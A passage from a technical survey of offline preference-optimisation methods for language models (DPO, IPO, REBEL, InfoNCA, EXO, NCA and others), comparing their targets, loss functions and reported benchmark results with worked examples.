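For example, suppose the vocabulary is "short", "clear", "vague" and "answer", all equally likely at first. The preferred response is "short clear answer" and the rejected one is "short vague answer". Each update raises the parameter for "clear" and lowers the one for "vague" by the same amount. The other two parameters don't change because both responses contain those words. The table uses β = 1.

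| Implicit reward gap g | Probability of "short clear answer" | Probability of "clear clear clear" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 15% |
| 6 | 0.19% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 96% |

DPO keeps moving down the table, while the squared loss stops where g equals the score gap. With a gap of 2, it stops while the good response is still more likely than at the start, but with a gap of 6, it stops after most of the fall in that response's probability. Real language models choose each word based on the previous ones, so they can favour "clear" in one position without favouring it everywhere. The example still shows that a finite target is safe only if it is also moderate.

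### IPO: the same gap for every pair

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), a fix that needs no reward model. Its reward for a response is the probability that people prefer it to a random response to the same prompt. Because this reward lies between 0 and 1, the KL penalty remains effective. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy can change the relative probability of two responses by a factor of at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, a paper from late 2025, still contrasts IPO with DPO in this way, because DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can outweigh the KL term.

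For a labelled pair, the IPO loss is

(log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β))².

Multiplying the bracketed term by β turns it into g − 1/2. IPO is therefore the squared distillation loss with a score gap of one half for every pair, apart from a constant factor. The half is the average of two targets, because the derivation includes each pair in both orders, with a target of g = 1 for one order and g = 0 for the other. Fisch and colleagues describe the special case as a reward of 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other, which is the same loss with β doubled.

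A constant gap is finite, but it is the same for a narrow win and a decisive one. The targets for different pairs can also conflict. Suppose the labels place A above B and B above C. IPO can set both gaps to 0.5, which puts A ahead of C by 1. If we add the label that A beats C, which already follows from the other two, that pair also gets a target of 0.5, and the best compromise reduces A's lead over C to 0.67. Fisch and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with longer chains. Score gaps avoid this conflict because they add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2.

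A policy can match the score difference between two responses and still give the better one the lower probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows the same for IPO, where a policy with zero loss can give the rejected response the higher probability if the reference policy favoured it strongly enough. Suppose the reference log-probabilities are −245 for the better response and −210 for the worse one, their scores differ by 1, and β = 0.1. Training should raise the better response's log-probability by 10 relative to the worse one's, which still leaves it 25 lower. The optimal policy has the same ordering, so this isn't a fitting error.

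### How large a shift a score gap requires

A score gap of s changes the relative probability of two responses by a factor of exp(s/β). The table gives this factor for A and D, whose scores differ by 3, and the effect of a half-point scoring error.

| β | Required change in relative probability | Extra factor from an error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 10¹³ | 148 |

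A developer who takes β = 0.1 from a DPO recipe and applies it to raw scores may therefore set an extreme target without noticing. DPO's labels have no units, but here β has to suit the units of the scores. Fisch and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 100 in their runs. Since only the ratio of the scores to β matters, it makes sense to check the typical gap before choosing β.

Response length also matters, because the same β can require small changes to per-token probabilities in an essay but large ones in a short answer. A factor of 10¹³ is a shift of about 30 in log-probability. Over 200 tokens, that averages 0.15 per token, a factor of 1.16, which a model can achieve with small changes. Over five tokens, it averages 6 per token, a factor of about 400.

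### REBEL and value-based calibration

REBEL, by Gao and colleagues, applies the same regression in rounds. In each round, it generates pairs from the current policy, scores them, and fits the score gaps. The previous round's policy takes the place of π_ref, so the loss limits how far the policy moves in each round but not its total distance from the starting model. If every round fitted perfectly, two rounds with β = 1 would give the same policy as one round with β = 0.5. In the four-response example, the probability of A would rise from 0.25 to 0.644 after the first round and 0.865 after the second.

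The first round is purely offline if all its responses come from the starting model. Gao and colleagues compared this case with DPO on the same pairs. They sampled five responses per UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with ArmoRM, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They then measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 instructions, correcting for length.

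| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 44.9 | 41.6 | 34.0 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3 | 41.8 | 34.5 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0 | 48.5 | 30.4 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 30.0 |

This comes close to isolating the effect of using score gaps instead of labels. Using score gaps gave an advantage of 3.4 points on one measure and almost none on the other two. Choosing the best and worst of five responses may have favoured DPO, because it leaves few near-ties, which labels misrepresent. The later rounds improved the AlpacaEval results but lowered the score on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts.

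*Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents value-based calibration, a fully offline method that keeps the original reference policy. The method divides each score gap by σ(x), the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. Its optimal policy is the usual one with β replaced by γσ(x), where γ is a constant set to 0.05. The effective β is 0.056 for scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, but 0.00056 for scores of 4.02, 4.01, 4.00 and 3.99. The pull towards the reference policy is therefore weakest for prompts whose scores differ least.

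Mao and colleagues also use every pair among the 8 or 16 responses to a prompt and give more weight to the pairs with the largest losses. With their settings, a pair whose loss is one unit higher counts about 150 times as much. This speeds up learning from hard pairs, but a pair may be hard to fit because one of its scores is wrong.

Mao and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and had GPT-4 compare it with a DPO model that learned from rankings by the same scorer. Their model's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 6.5 percentage points on Anthropic's dialogue data and by 20.9 points on Reddit summaries. Two doctoral students who compared outputs without knowing which method produced them found a similar pattern, with margins of 7 and 17 points. Mao and colleagues attribute the larger margin on summaries to the scorer's closer agreement with human preferences, which was 73.3%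 on the summaries and 67.8% on the dialogues. One would expect this of a method that relies on the size of the scores, but two datasets are too few to establish it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of matching score differences, because the normalisation and weighting changed as well.

### DRDO: scores and preferences together

Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) drop the reference policy in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*. Their method, direct reward distillation and policy optimization (DRDO), is meant for pairs in which people only weakly prefer one response. Both responses had the same score in about 17% of the UltraFeedback pairs they examined.

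DRDO adds a small linear layer to the policy, which predicts a reward r̂ for each response. The loss for a pair has two parts:

(s − (r̂_w − r̂_l))² − α(1 − p_w)^γ log(π(y_w|x) / (1 − π(y_l|x))).

Here, s is the teacher's score for y_w minus its score for y_l, and p_w = σ(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)) measures how strongly the policy favours the preferred response, y_w. Nath and colleagues set α = 0.1 and γ = 2. The weight (1 − p_w)² is 0.25 when the policy gives both responses equal probability and close to zero when it gives y_w a much higher probability than y_l, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy has not yet learned.

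The squared part resembles the loss of Fisch and colleagues, but it fits the output of the added layer instead of the policy's probabilities, so it can affect the text only through the internal layers that the added layer shares with the policy. Developers discard the added layer after training. A perfect fit therefore doesn't determine which responses the policy will write, and Theorem 1 doesn't apply. Only the second part, which needs preference labels, changes the probabilities directly.

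Without a reference policy, nothing corrects p_w for length. If the rejected response is much longer, p_w can be nearly 1 from the start, and the pair then contributes almost nothing to the preference part of the loss.

Nath and colleagues argue that the squared loss of Fisch and colleagues also has degenerate solutions, in which near-tied pairs have an infinite probability ratio. This conflicts with their own assumption that rewards are finite. A finite score gap s gives a finite ratio, exp(s/β), which is 1 for a tie. The argument would hold only if the reward model's scores grew without limit.

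In their main test, they trained Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, on Reddit summaries and then had it summarise news articles. GPT-4o preferred DRDO's summaries to DPO's 79% to 81% of the time, depending on the training data, and preferred them by similar margins to summaries from an ensemble version of Fisch and colleagues' method. DRDO's advantage over DPO looks more modest when each is compared with human-written summaries, which won 52.8% of the time against DRDO and 58.5% against DPO.

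Removing either part of the loss made the results worse. On 40 prompts, the full method beat the version with only the preference part 85% to 15% and the version with only the squared part 90% to 10%. The second result is unsurprising because the squared part alone never trains the probabilities directly.

Dropping the reference policy saves memory but lets the policy move further from the starting model. After 400 training steps, DRDO's KL divergence from the starting model was 1.63 per token, compared with 0.44 for DPO with β = 0.1. By the reward model's scores, DRDO beat the starting model on 33 of 40 prompts and DPO on 31.

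## Turning scores into target probabilities

With a squared loss, pairs with extreme score gaps can dominate training. An alternative is to convert the scores into probabilities and train the policy to match them. This limits each pair's influence on training, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The method also extends easily from two responses to any number.

### Hard, smoothed and soft labels for a pair

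Let g again be the policy's implicit reward for y₁ minus its implicit reward for y₂. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the policy then predicts that y₁ is the better response with probability σ(g). If the target for this probability is q, the cross-entropy loss is

−q log σ(g) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(g)).

The loss is lowest when σ(g) = q, which means g = log(q / (1 − q)). The choice of q therefore sets the target value of the gap g.

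| Label | Target q for the better response | Gap g at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (DPO) | 1 | infinite |
| Smoothed (cDPO) with c = 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Soft, from a score gap s | σ(s/α) | s/α |

A hard label, meaning a target probability of 1, gives the DPO loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, replaces the 1 with a constant c because some labels may be wrong. This makes the gap finite, but as with IPO, it is the same for narrow and decisive wins.

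A soft label depends on the scores divided by the temperature α, a positive number. Responses A and D from the four-response example have scores that differ by 3, so α = 1 gives a target of 0.953. This is the share of comparisons in which people would choose A over D if their choices followed the scores, so one soft label stands in for many human judgments of the same pair. With the same α, the target is 0.731 for A and B, and 0.5 for any two responses with equal scores.

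The derivative of the loss with respect to g is σ(g) − q. At the start, when g = 0, its magnitude is 0.49 for a score gap of 5 and 0.50 for a gap of 30, so the outlier has almost no extra influence. But the loss also enforces large gaps less precisely. Missing the target gap by one point raises the loss by about 0.12 for a tie, 0.02 for a score gap of 3 and only 0.00002 for a gap of 10. This tradeoff is often sensible, because the comparisons used to train a Bradley-Terry reward model barely constrain its large gaps.

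### Softmax targets for a group

For K responses, the usual target is a softmax of the scores:

q_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α).

The policy's prediction is a softmax of its implicit rewards h_i = β log(π(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x)):

p_i = exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j).

Training minimises the cross-entropy −Σ q_i log p_i, which for K = 2 is the pair loss above. As with score differences, any constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels, and so does β log Z(x).

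The prediction p_i measures how much training has raised the probability of response i compared with the rest of the group. This differs from the probability that the policy writes response i, so p_i can match a high target even if the response is still very unlikely.

The table shows the targets for the four-response example at three temperatures.

| Response | Score | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
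|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.99995 | 0.644 | 0.289 |
| B | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.237 | 0.261 |
| C | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.087 | 0.236 |
| D | −1 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.032 | 0.214 |

With α = 1, the targets equal the optimal policy's probabilities for β = 1, but only because the example's reference policy gives all four responses the same probability and no other responses are possible.

The gradient of the loss is a difference of two softmaxes, as Sun and colleagues show:

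β Σ_i (p_i − q_i) ∇log π(y_i|x).

Training moves the parameters the opposite way, so it pushes a response up if its target is higher than the policy's prediction and down if the target is lower. At the start, every p_i is 0.25. With α = 1, the pushes q_i − p_i are +0.394 for A, −0.013 for B, −0.163 for C and −0.218 for D. With α = 0.1, they are +0.75 for A and −0.25 for each of the others, so the order of B, C and D has no effect.

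With α = 10, the pushes are +0.039, +0.011, −0.014 and −0.036, nearly proportional to each score's distance from the mean. At high temperatures, the loss therefore comes close to matching score differences by least squares, as Hinton and colleagues found for classifiers. As α decreases, the loss shifts from this behavior to that of DPO.

Subtracting p_i is essential. The targets q_i are all positive, so a gradient with only the q_i would raise the probability of every response in the group, including the worst. Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *BRAIn* with a method that trains on softmax targets. With the subtraction, their reward model scored the trained policy's responses above the dataset's good responses 95.4% of the time on Anthropic's dialogue data, compared with 58.3% without it. On Reddit summaries, removing the subtraction lowered the figure from 95.2% to 61.1%.

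Since the pushes sum to zero, the loss controls only how likely the responses are relative to one another. They can all become less likely at the same time, as can also happen with DPO. Chen and colleagues designed a second loss, NCA, to prevent this by giving each response an absolute target.

### Which response came from the optimal policy?

Chen and colleagues derive the softmax target from a classification problem, so it isn't just a convenient way to make scores sum to 1. They call the resulting method InfoNCA, after InfoNCE, a loss widely used to train image and text models by contrasting examples.

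Suppose that someone draws one response to a prompt from the optimal policy π* and K − 1 responses from the reference policy, then shuffles them. The task is to work out which response came from π*. If it was response i, the probability of drawing this set is

π*(y_i|x) Π_{j≠i} π_ref(y_j|x) = (π*(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x)) Π_j π_ref(y_j|x).

The product on the right runs over all K responses, so it is the same for every i. Each position was equally likely beforehand, and Bayes' rule gives

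P(i) = (π*(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x)) / Σ_j (π*(y_j|x) / π_ref(y_j|x)).

If α is the coefficient of the KL penalty, the optimal policy has π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x). The partition function cancels, leaving

P(i) = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α).

This is the softmax target. The paper's main text omits α from the result, but the proof includes it, and the result is correct without it only when α = 1.

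Replacing π* in Bayes' rule with π, the policy in training, gives an estimate of the same probabilities. This estimate is a softmax of log(π/π_ref), which is the prediction p_i with β = 1. Minimising the cross-entropy moves the estimate towards the correct probabilities.

The derivation so far needs samples from π*, which are unavailable. Chen and colleagues therefore draw all K responses from the reference policy and weight each by exp(r_i/α) / Z(x), estimating Z(x) by averaging exp(r/α) over the group. This estimate is very poor for small α, but the error does little harm because it multiplies the whole loss for a group by one number. This changes how much the group counts but not which predictions minimise its loss.

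The same targets are correct when the responses come from a model μ other than the reference policy. The choice of μ affects the result only when the policy doesn't fit the targets exactly. Pandey and colleagues correct for this effect by multiplying both exp(r_i/α) and the policy's ratio π/π_ref by π_ref(y_i|x) / μ(y_i|x), which gives less weight to responses that μ is much more likely to produce than the reference policy is.

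The correction requires the log-probability of each response under the model that generated it, which a dataset of plain text does not contain. The correction can also be extreme, since a difference of 20 in log-probability over a whole response is a factor of nearly 500 million in probability. Pandey and colleagues average log-probabilities over tokens, which makes such factors manageable but departs from the derivation. In their experiments, an earlier version of the policy generated the responses.

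DPO is a limiting case of InfoNCA. With two responses (K = 2), as the temperature α approaches 0, the target for the higher-scoring response w approaches 1 and the loss becomes −log σ(h_w − h_l), where l is the other response. If the two scores are tied, the target stays at 0.5 at any temperature. With four responses, the same limit puts all the target probability on the best response, and the loss compares it with the other three at once.

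### One framework for targets and distances

Sun and colleagues classify many offline methods by the implicit reward gap that training aims for and by how the loss measures the distance from that gap. Their framework, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), developed from the loss that NVIDIA used for Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct in 2024. The scaling constant η in RPO has the same role as 1/α.

| Method | Target for the implicit reward gap | Distance |
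|---|---|---|
| DPO | infinite | KL |
| cDPO | log(c / (1 − c)) | KL |
| IPO | 1/2 | squared |
| Fisch and colleagues' distillation | score gap | squared |
| BRAIn | score gap / α | KL |
| RPO, KL version | η × score gap | KL |

"KL" here is the divergence between the target probabilities and the policy's predictions, KL(q ‖ p). It equals the cross-entropy minus a term that doesn't depend on the policy, so the two losses have the same gradient. Sun and colleagues' table omits InfoNCA, but the K-response form of their KL loss is InfoNCA with η = 1/α.

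The table separates differences in target from differences in how distance is measured, which comparisons between named methods often mix up. DPO and BRAIn measure distance in the same way but have different targets. Because BRAIn and the method of Fisch and colleagues have the same target, up to scale, and differ in how they measure distance, comparing these two does not show the value of scores over labels.

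Other methods fit if the definition of a score is broad enough. Direct Nash optimization (DNO), for example, scores a response by its probability of beating the policy's own responses. SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference policy, fits only loosely. Sun and colleagues reproduce it with a reference policy whose log-probability is proportional to the response's length, and they acknowledge that this is not a valid probability distribution. Their version also subtracts a multiple of the length from the response's log-probability, whereas SimPO divides the log-probability by the length.

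### What α and β each control

The derivation of InfoNCA has β = 1, but in practice Chen and colleagues keep DPO's β in the implicit reward. A perfect fit then means that β log(π/π_ref) equals r/α plus a constant, so

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / (αβ)).

The product αβ takes the place of β in the KL-regularised objective. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a general objective that contains both α and β. If the model can fit the targets exactly, only the product matters.

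Training usually stops well before an exact fit, in which case α and β have different effects. The temperature α determines which responses have clearly different target probabilities, and β determines how far the log-probabilities must move for the predictions to match the targets. In the four-response example, two settings with αβ = 0.1 both have an optimal policy that raises the log-probability of A relative to that of D by 30.

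With α = 0.1 and β = 1, the policy's prediction for A reaches 0.999 once training has raised A's log-probability by about 8 relative to each of the others. The gradient is then nearly zero, so training makes little further progress towards a lead of 30. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the same lead of 8 gives A a prediction of only 0.43 against a target of 0.644, so training continues. In a run of limited length, a small β with a moderate α therefore tends to move the policy further from the reference.

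With the squared loss, multiplying the scores by a number has the same effect as dividing β by that number, so Sun and colleagues fixed η at 1. They tuned both η and β for the KL loss.

Ji and colleagues tested different splits between α and β on Anthropic's dialogue data, using their own loss and keeping αβ at 0.05. As β rose from 0.05 to 1, the share of responses that the reward model preferred to the dataset's good responses fell from 88.4% to 84.8%, which fits the reasoning above. GPT-4's preference was highest (60.0%) with β = 0.5 and α = 0.1, and lowest (52.0%) with β = 1. GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts, so most of the differences between the four settings could be due to chance.

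The product αβ can also be so small that training cannot reach the optimal policy. With Chen and colleagues' default of α = β = 0.01, a one-point lead on UltraFeedback's 10-point scale would require a shift of 10,000 in relative log-probability. No training run comes near that, so the final policy depends on when training stops. The targets are almost hard labels, since even a half-point lead makes one response e⁵⁰ times as probable as the other.

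One recent method keeps softmax scores but limits the target. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, train text-to-image models on groups of images that a reward model has scored in advance. Each image gets a weight w_i = q_i − 1/N, where N is the number of images in the group. Training raises the implicit rewards in proportion to these weights and adds a penalty, with strength λ, on the squares of the implicit rewards. The optimal implicit reward is

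N w_i / (2λ).

With the four scores from the example, α = 1 and λ = 1, the optimal implicit rewards are 0.79, −0.03, −0.33 and −0.44. They can never differ by more than N/(2λ), however extreme the scores. But the gap between A and B is 0.81 and the gap between C and D is only 0.11, although the original scores differ by one point in both pairs. The policy therefore learns mainly to favour the best response, and is not the optimal policy for the original scores. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier preference methods on two versions of Stable Diffusion. The implicit reward can only be approximated for image models of this type, so the results may not carry over to text.

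### What soft labels and larger groups add

Pandey and colleagues provide the most informative comparison of targets because they changed one feature at a time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's dialogue data, with 32 responses per prompt and α = 1. The table gives win rates against the dataset's good responses, as judged by the reward model used in training and by Mixtral-8x7B, a separate language model.

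| Training target | Reward model | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, 16 pairs | 87.4% | 66.7% |
| Soft labels, 16 pairs | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Softmax over all 32 responses | 93.3% | 73.9% |
| Softmax, with new samples from the policy at intervals | 95.4% | 74.4% |

With Mixtral as the judge, soft labels raised the win rate by 2.6 points, and comparing the whole group at once raised it by another 4.6. The 95% margins on these win rates are about ±1.3 points, so the effect of grouping is clear and the effect of soft labels is somewhat less clear. The first three rows all use a fixed set of samples from the reference policy. Refreshing the samples raised the win rate by 2.1 points with the reward model as the judge, but by only 0.5 with Mixtral, which is within the margin of error.

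The benefit of larger groups levelled off at eight responses. Pairs gained more slowly but kept improving up to 32.

Chen and colleagues tested InfoNCA on UltraFeedback, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They compared it with DPO on one pair per prompt, on three pairs (the best response against each of the others) and on all six possible pairs. GPT-4 graded answers out of 10 on MT-bench, a set of multi-turn questions, and also judged answers on AlpacaEval. People compared MT-bench answers with those of the one-pair DPO model.

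| Training | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Human win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.45 | 85.20% | – |
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.60% | 50.0% |
| DPO, three pairs | 7.22 | 91.60% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA, four responses | 7.63 | 92.35% | 56.9% |

InfoNCA did best on both GPT-4 measures, and training DPO on all six pairs gave no comparable gain. But GPT-4 also produced the ratings in UltraFeedback, so these measures partly test how well each method transfers GPT-4's preferences. The human judges, who did not produce the ratings, liked three-pair DPO about as much as InfoNCA. The one-pair DPO model is the published chatbot Zephyr-β, so its training may have differed in more than the loss.

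The results also show little about graded targets if InfoNCA ran at its default temperature, where the targets are nearly hard labels. InfoNCA and three-pair DPO then learn from almost the same information, namely that one response beats the other three. At the start of training, they push the four responses in the same proportions. Later, InfoNCA pushes hardest against whichever weaker response the policy currently favours most. Chen and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.01 to 3.33 and found that the MT-bench score was more sensitive to β than to α.

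The reported average gain from using more responses combines InfoNCA with NCA. For InfoNCA alone, MT-bench rose from 7.38 with two responses to 7.59 with three and 7.63 with four. AlpacaEval fell from 90.7% with two to 90.2% with three, then rose to 92.4% with four. Sun and colleagues used a different dataset and scorer and found no clear gain from four responses over two.

When Chen and colleagues removed the reference policy from InfoNCA's implicit reward, the MT-bench score dropped to 4.65, well below the starting model's. Adding an ordinary supervised loss to this version brought the score back up to 7.15.

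### The direction of the KL divergence

The divergence KL(q ‖ p) averages log(q_i/p_i), weighted by the target probabilities q_i. It is large when the policy predicts a low probability for a response with a high target. KL(p ‖ q) averages log(p_i/q_i), weighted by the policy's predictions p_i, and is large when the policy predicts a high probability for a response with a low target. Sun and colleagues call KL(q ‖ p) "backward", while Ji and colleagues call it "forward".

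Both divergences are zero only when p = q, so a student that can match every target ends up at the same policy with either one. If it can't, the direction of the divergence determines which errors it makes. Suppose a prompt has a good short response, a muddled medium-length one and a good long one, and the student can only favour longer or shorter responses, to an adjustable degree.

| Response | Target | Best fit under KL(q ‖ p) | Best fit under KL(p ‖ q) |
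|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.495 | 0.333 | 0.001 |
| Medium | 0.010 | 0.333 | 0.031 |
| Long | 0.495 | 0.333 | 0.968 |

Under KL(q ‖ p), the student assigns probability to both good responses, but also to the bad one between them. Under KL(p ‖ q), it drops one good response and mostly avoids the bad one. Favouring the short response instead would fit equally well. Statisticians call the first behaviour mean-seeking or mode-covering and the second mode-seeking.

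Maximising the KL-regularised objective means minimising KL(π ‖ π*), where π is the policy and π* is the target, whereas the cross-entropy loss puts the target first. Ji and colleagues proved that the gradient of the softmax cross-entropy approaches that of KL(π* ‖ π) as the number of responses K drawn from the reference policy grows without limit. Even with unlimited data, a student with limited capacity trained this way is optimised towards a different policy from online reinforcement learning.

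Their method, efficient exact optimization (EXO), therefore minimises KL(p ‖ q) over the group. They proved that in the same limit of very large groups, its gradient is proportional to that of the KL-regularised objective, whatever the student's limitations. However, their main experiments used groups of four responses.

EXO can't use hard labels directly, because KL(p ‖ q) is infinite when a target is zero and the prediction is not. For labelled pairs, Ji and colleagues set the targets to 0.999 and 0.001, so the implicit reward gap has a finite optimum of 6.9.

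The two losses also push differently during training. In EXO, the push on response i is p_i (KL(p ‖ q) − log(p_i/q_i)), so a response with a very low prediction gets only a small push. Suppose that the predictions for A, B, C and D have reached 0.01, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33, and the targets are those for α = 1. Cross-entropy pushes A up by 0.63 and the others down. EXO pushes A up by only 0.05 and B by 0.31, and mostly pushes D down. The policy therefore moves towards the best response among those to which it still gives substantial probability.

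Ji and colleagues compared the losses on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.5. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's output to the dataset's good response.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on labelled pairs | 30.5% | 37.0% |
| Softmax targets, KL(q ‖ p) | 41.0% | 49.0% |
| Softmax targets, KL(p ‖ q) (EXO) | 64.0% | 60.0% |
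| PPO | 52.0% | 52.0% |

Replacing labelled pairs with softmax targets improved results on both tasks, and reversing the divergence improved them further. The second gain may be overstated because Ji and colleagues tuned α and β for EXO and used the same values for the other offline methods, and because GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts per task.

In a smaller test, Ji and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, EXO reached higher rewards than the cross-entropy loss. Increasing the number of responses from four to eight made the cross-entropy policy worse, which they attribute to mean-seeking.

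Pandey and colleagues used the same direction, KL(q ‖ p), but found the opposite. Their results improved up to eight responses and then held steady. They used a larger student and a higher temperature, either of which could explain the difference. A larger student can fit the targets more closely, and a higher temperature softens the targets, so they are less likely to contain sharp distinctions that the student cannot represent. Neither group tested the other's method, so it is unclear how much the direction matters for large models.

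The choice of divergence also depends on how diverse the answers should be and how far the reward model can be trusted. KL(q ‖ p) suits tasks with several good kinds of answer, provided the student can represent them all. KL(p ‖ q) concentrates on the answers that the reward model scores highest, and Ji and colleagues warn that it therefore depends more on those answers being good.

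## Fitting an absolute target for each single response

Score gaps and softmax targets are relative, so training on them can make every stored response less likely and shift probability to unscored responses. An absolute target instead specifies how much the probability of a single response should rise or fall.

### When every stored response becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this problem likelihood displacement. Training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Their analysis covers any loss that depends on the difference between two log-probabilities, including those of DPO, IPO and REBEL. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

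They produced both kinds in a very simple setting. They trained each model with DPO on one prompt, a statement to agree or disagree with, and each response was a single token. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
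| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows the cause. Suppose the first coordinate measures how strongly a word affirms and the second how plain it is, with "No" at (−2, 1), "Never" at (−3, 0) and "Yes" at (2, 1). A token's logit, its raw score before the softmax, is the dot product of its vector with the network's hidden embedding of the text so far. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves that embedding in the direction (−2, 1) − (−3, 0) = (1, 1). One step in this direction changes the logit of "Never" by −3, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +3. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains most because the subtraction cancels the negative meaning the two words share.

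For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity using the hidden embeddings at every position. If H_w and H_l are the sums of these embeddings over the preferred and the other response, their score for a pair is H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w. They trained models on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs. The preferred responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring subsets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

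The same mechanism can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each unsafe prompt and labelled refusals as better. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so DPO had to lower the probability of one refusal relative to the other. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised the refusal rate instead. Adding an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response also raised it, but by less.

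Razin and colleagues found similar displacement with IPO, so a finite target for the gap is not enough to prevent displacement. Matching the gap to the difference in scores should still help with near-duplicates. Two similar refusals usually have similar scores, so their target gap is close to zero and training should do little to separate them. Razin and colleagues did not test this.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also describes probability concentrating on outputs the model already favours, while both responses in the pair become less likely. Chen and colleagues found that the likelihood of the best response fell under both DPO and InfoNCA.

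### What an absolute target fixes

Under the optimal policy, the implicit reward of a response is its score minus β log Z(x). A loss for one response can therefore be

(r(x, y) − β log Z(x) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)))².

This loss doesn't need a second response for comparison. In the four-response example with β = 1, log Z(x) is 1.054, so the target for A is 2 − 1.054 = 0.946. Meeting this target raises A's probability from 0.25 to 0.644.

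Suppose again that the dataset contains only A and D. Matching their score gap allowed a policy that gave C a probability of 0.9 and had an expected score of 0.19. Absolute targets rule out that policy because they require a probability of 0.644 for A and 0.032 for D. The targets don't determine how B and C split the remaining 0.324, but even if C gets all of it, the expected score is 1.26.

The guarantee is much weaker for a real language model. If four stored responses each have a probability of 10⁻³⁰, multiplying those probabilities by ten still leaves almost all the probability on other responses. The targets keep the probabilities of the stored responses from collapsing, but how the model distributes the rest depends on how it generalises.

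An absolute target can also require stored responses to become less likely. In the example, only A should become more likely. B scores above the average of 0.5, but its target is −0.054 because the optimal policy concentrates on A. A drop in likelihood is an error only if it takes the response below its target.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the missing normalisation of the implicit reward. For any real policy, the average of π/π_ref over reference samples is exactly 1, but a loss on gaps doesn't use this fact. The paper proposes a penalty that keeps the total probability of the two responses in a pair constant. The penalty is simpler than an absolute target because it doesn't require Z(x), but it doesn't set a target probability for each response.

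Z(x) cancels when a method compares two responses to the same prompt, but a method that fits each response separately has to estimate it, learn it, or change the reward so that the value of Z(x) is known.

### NCA: estimating Z(x) from the stored group

NCA, which Chen and colleagues proposed alongside InfoNCA, derives its target from a guessing game about one response. A fair coin decides whether the response comes from the optimal policy or the reference policy. By Bayes' rule, with α as the KL coefficient, the probability that it came from the optimal policy is

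π*(y|x) / (π*(y|x) + π_ref(y|x)) = exp(r/α) / (Z(x) + exp(r/α)).

With α = 1, this is 0.72 for A and 0.11 for D. The prediction of the policy in training is σ(h), where h is its implicit reward for the response. At the start of training, h = 0, so the prediction is 0.5 for every response.

For K stored responses with softmax targets q_i, the loss is

−Σ_i [q_i log σ(h_i) + (1/K) log σ(−h_i)].

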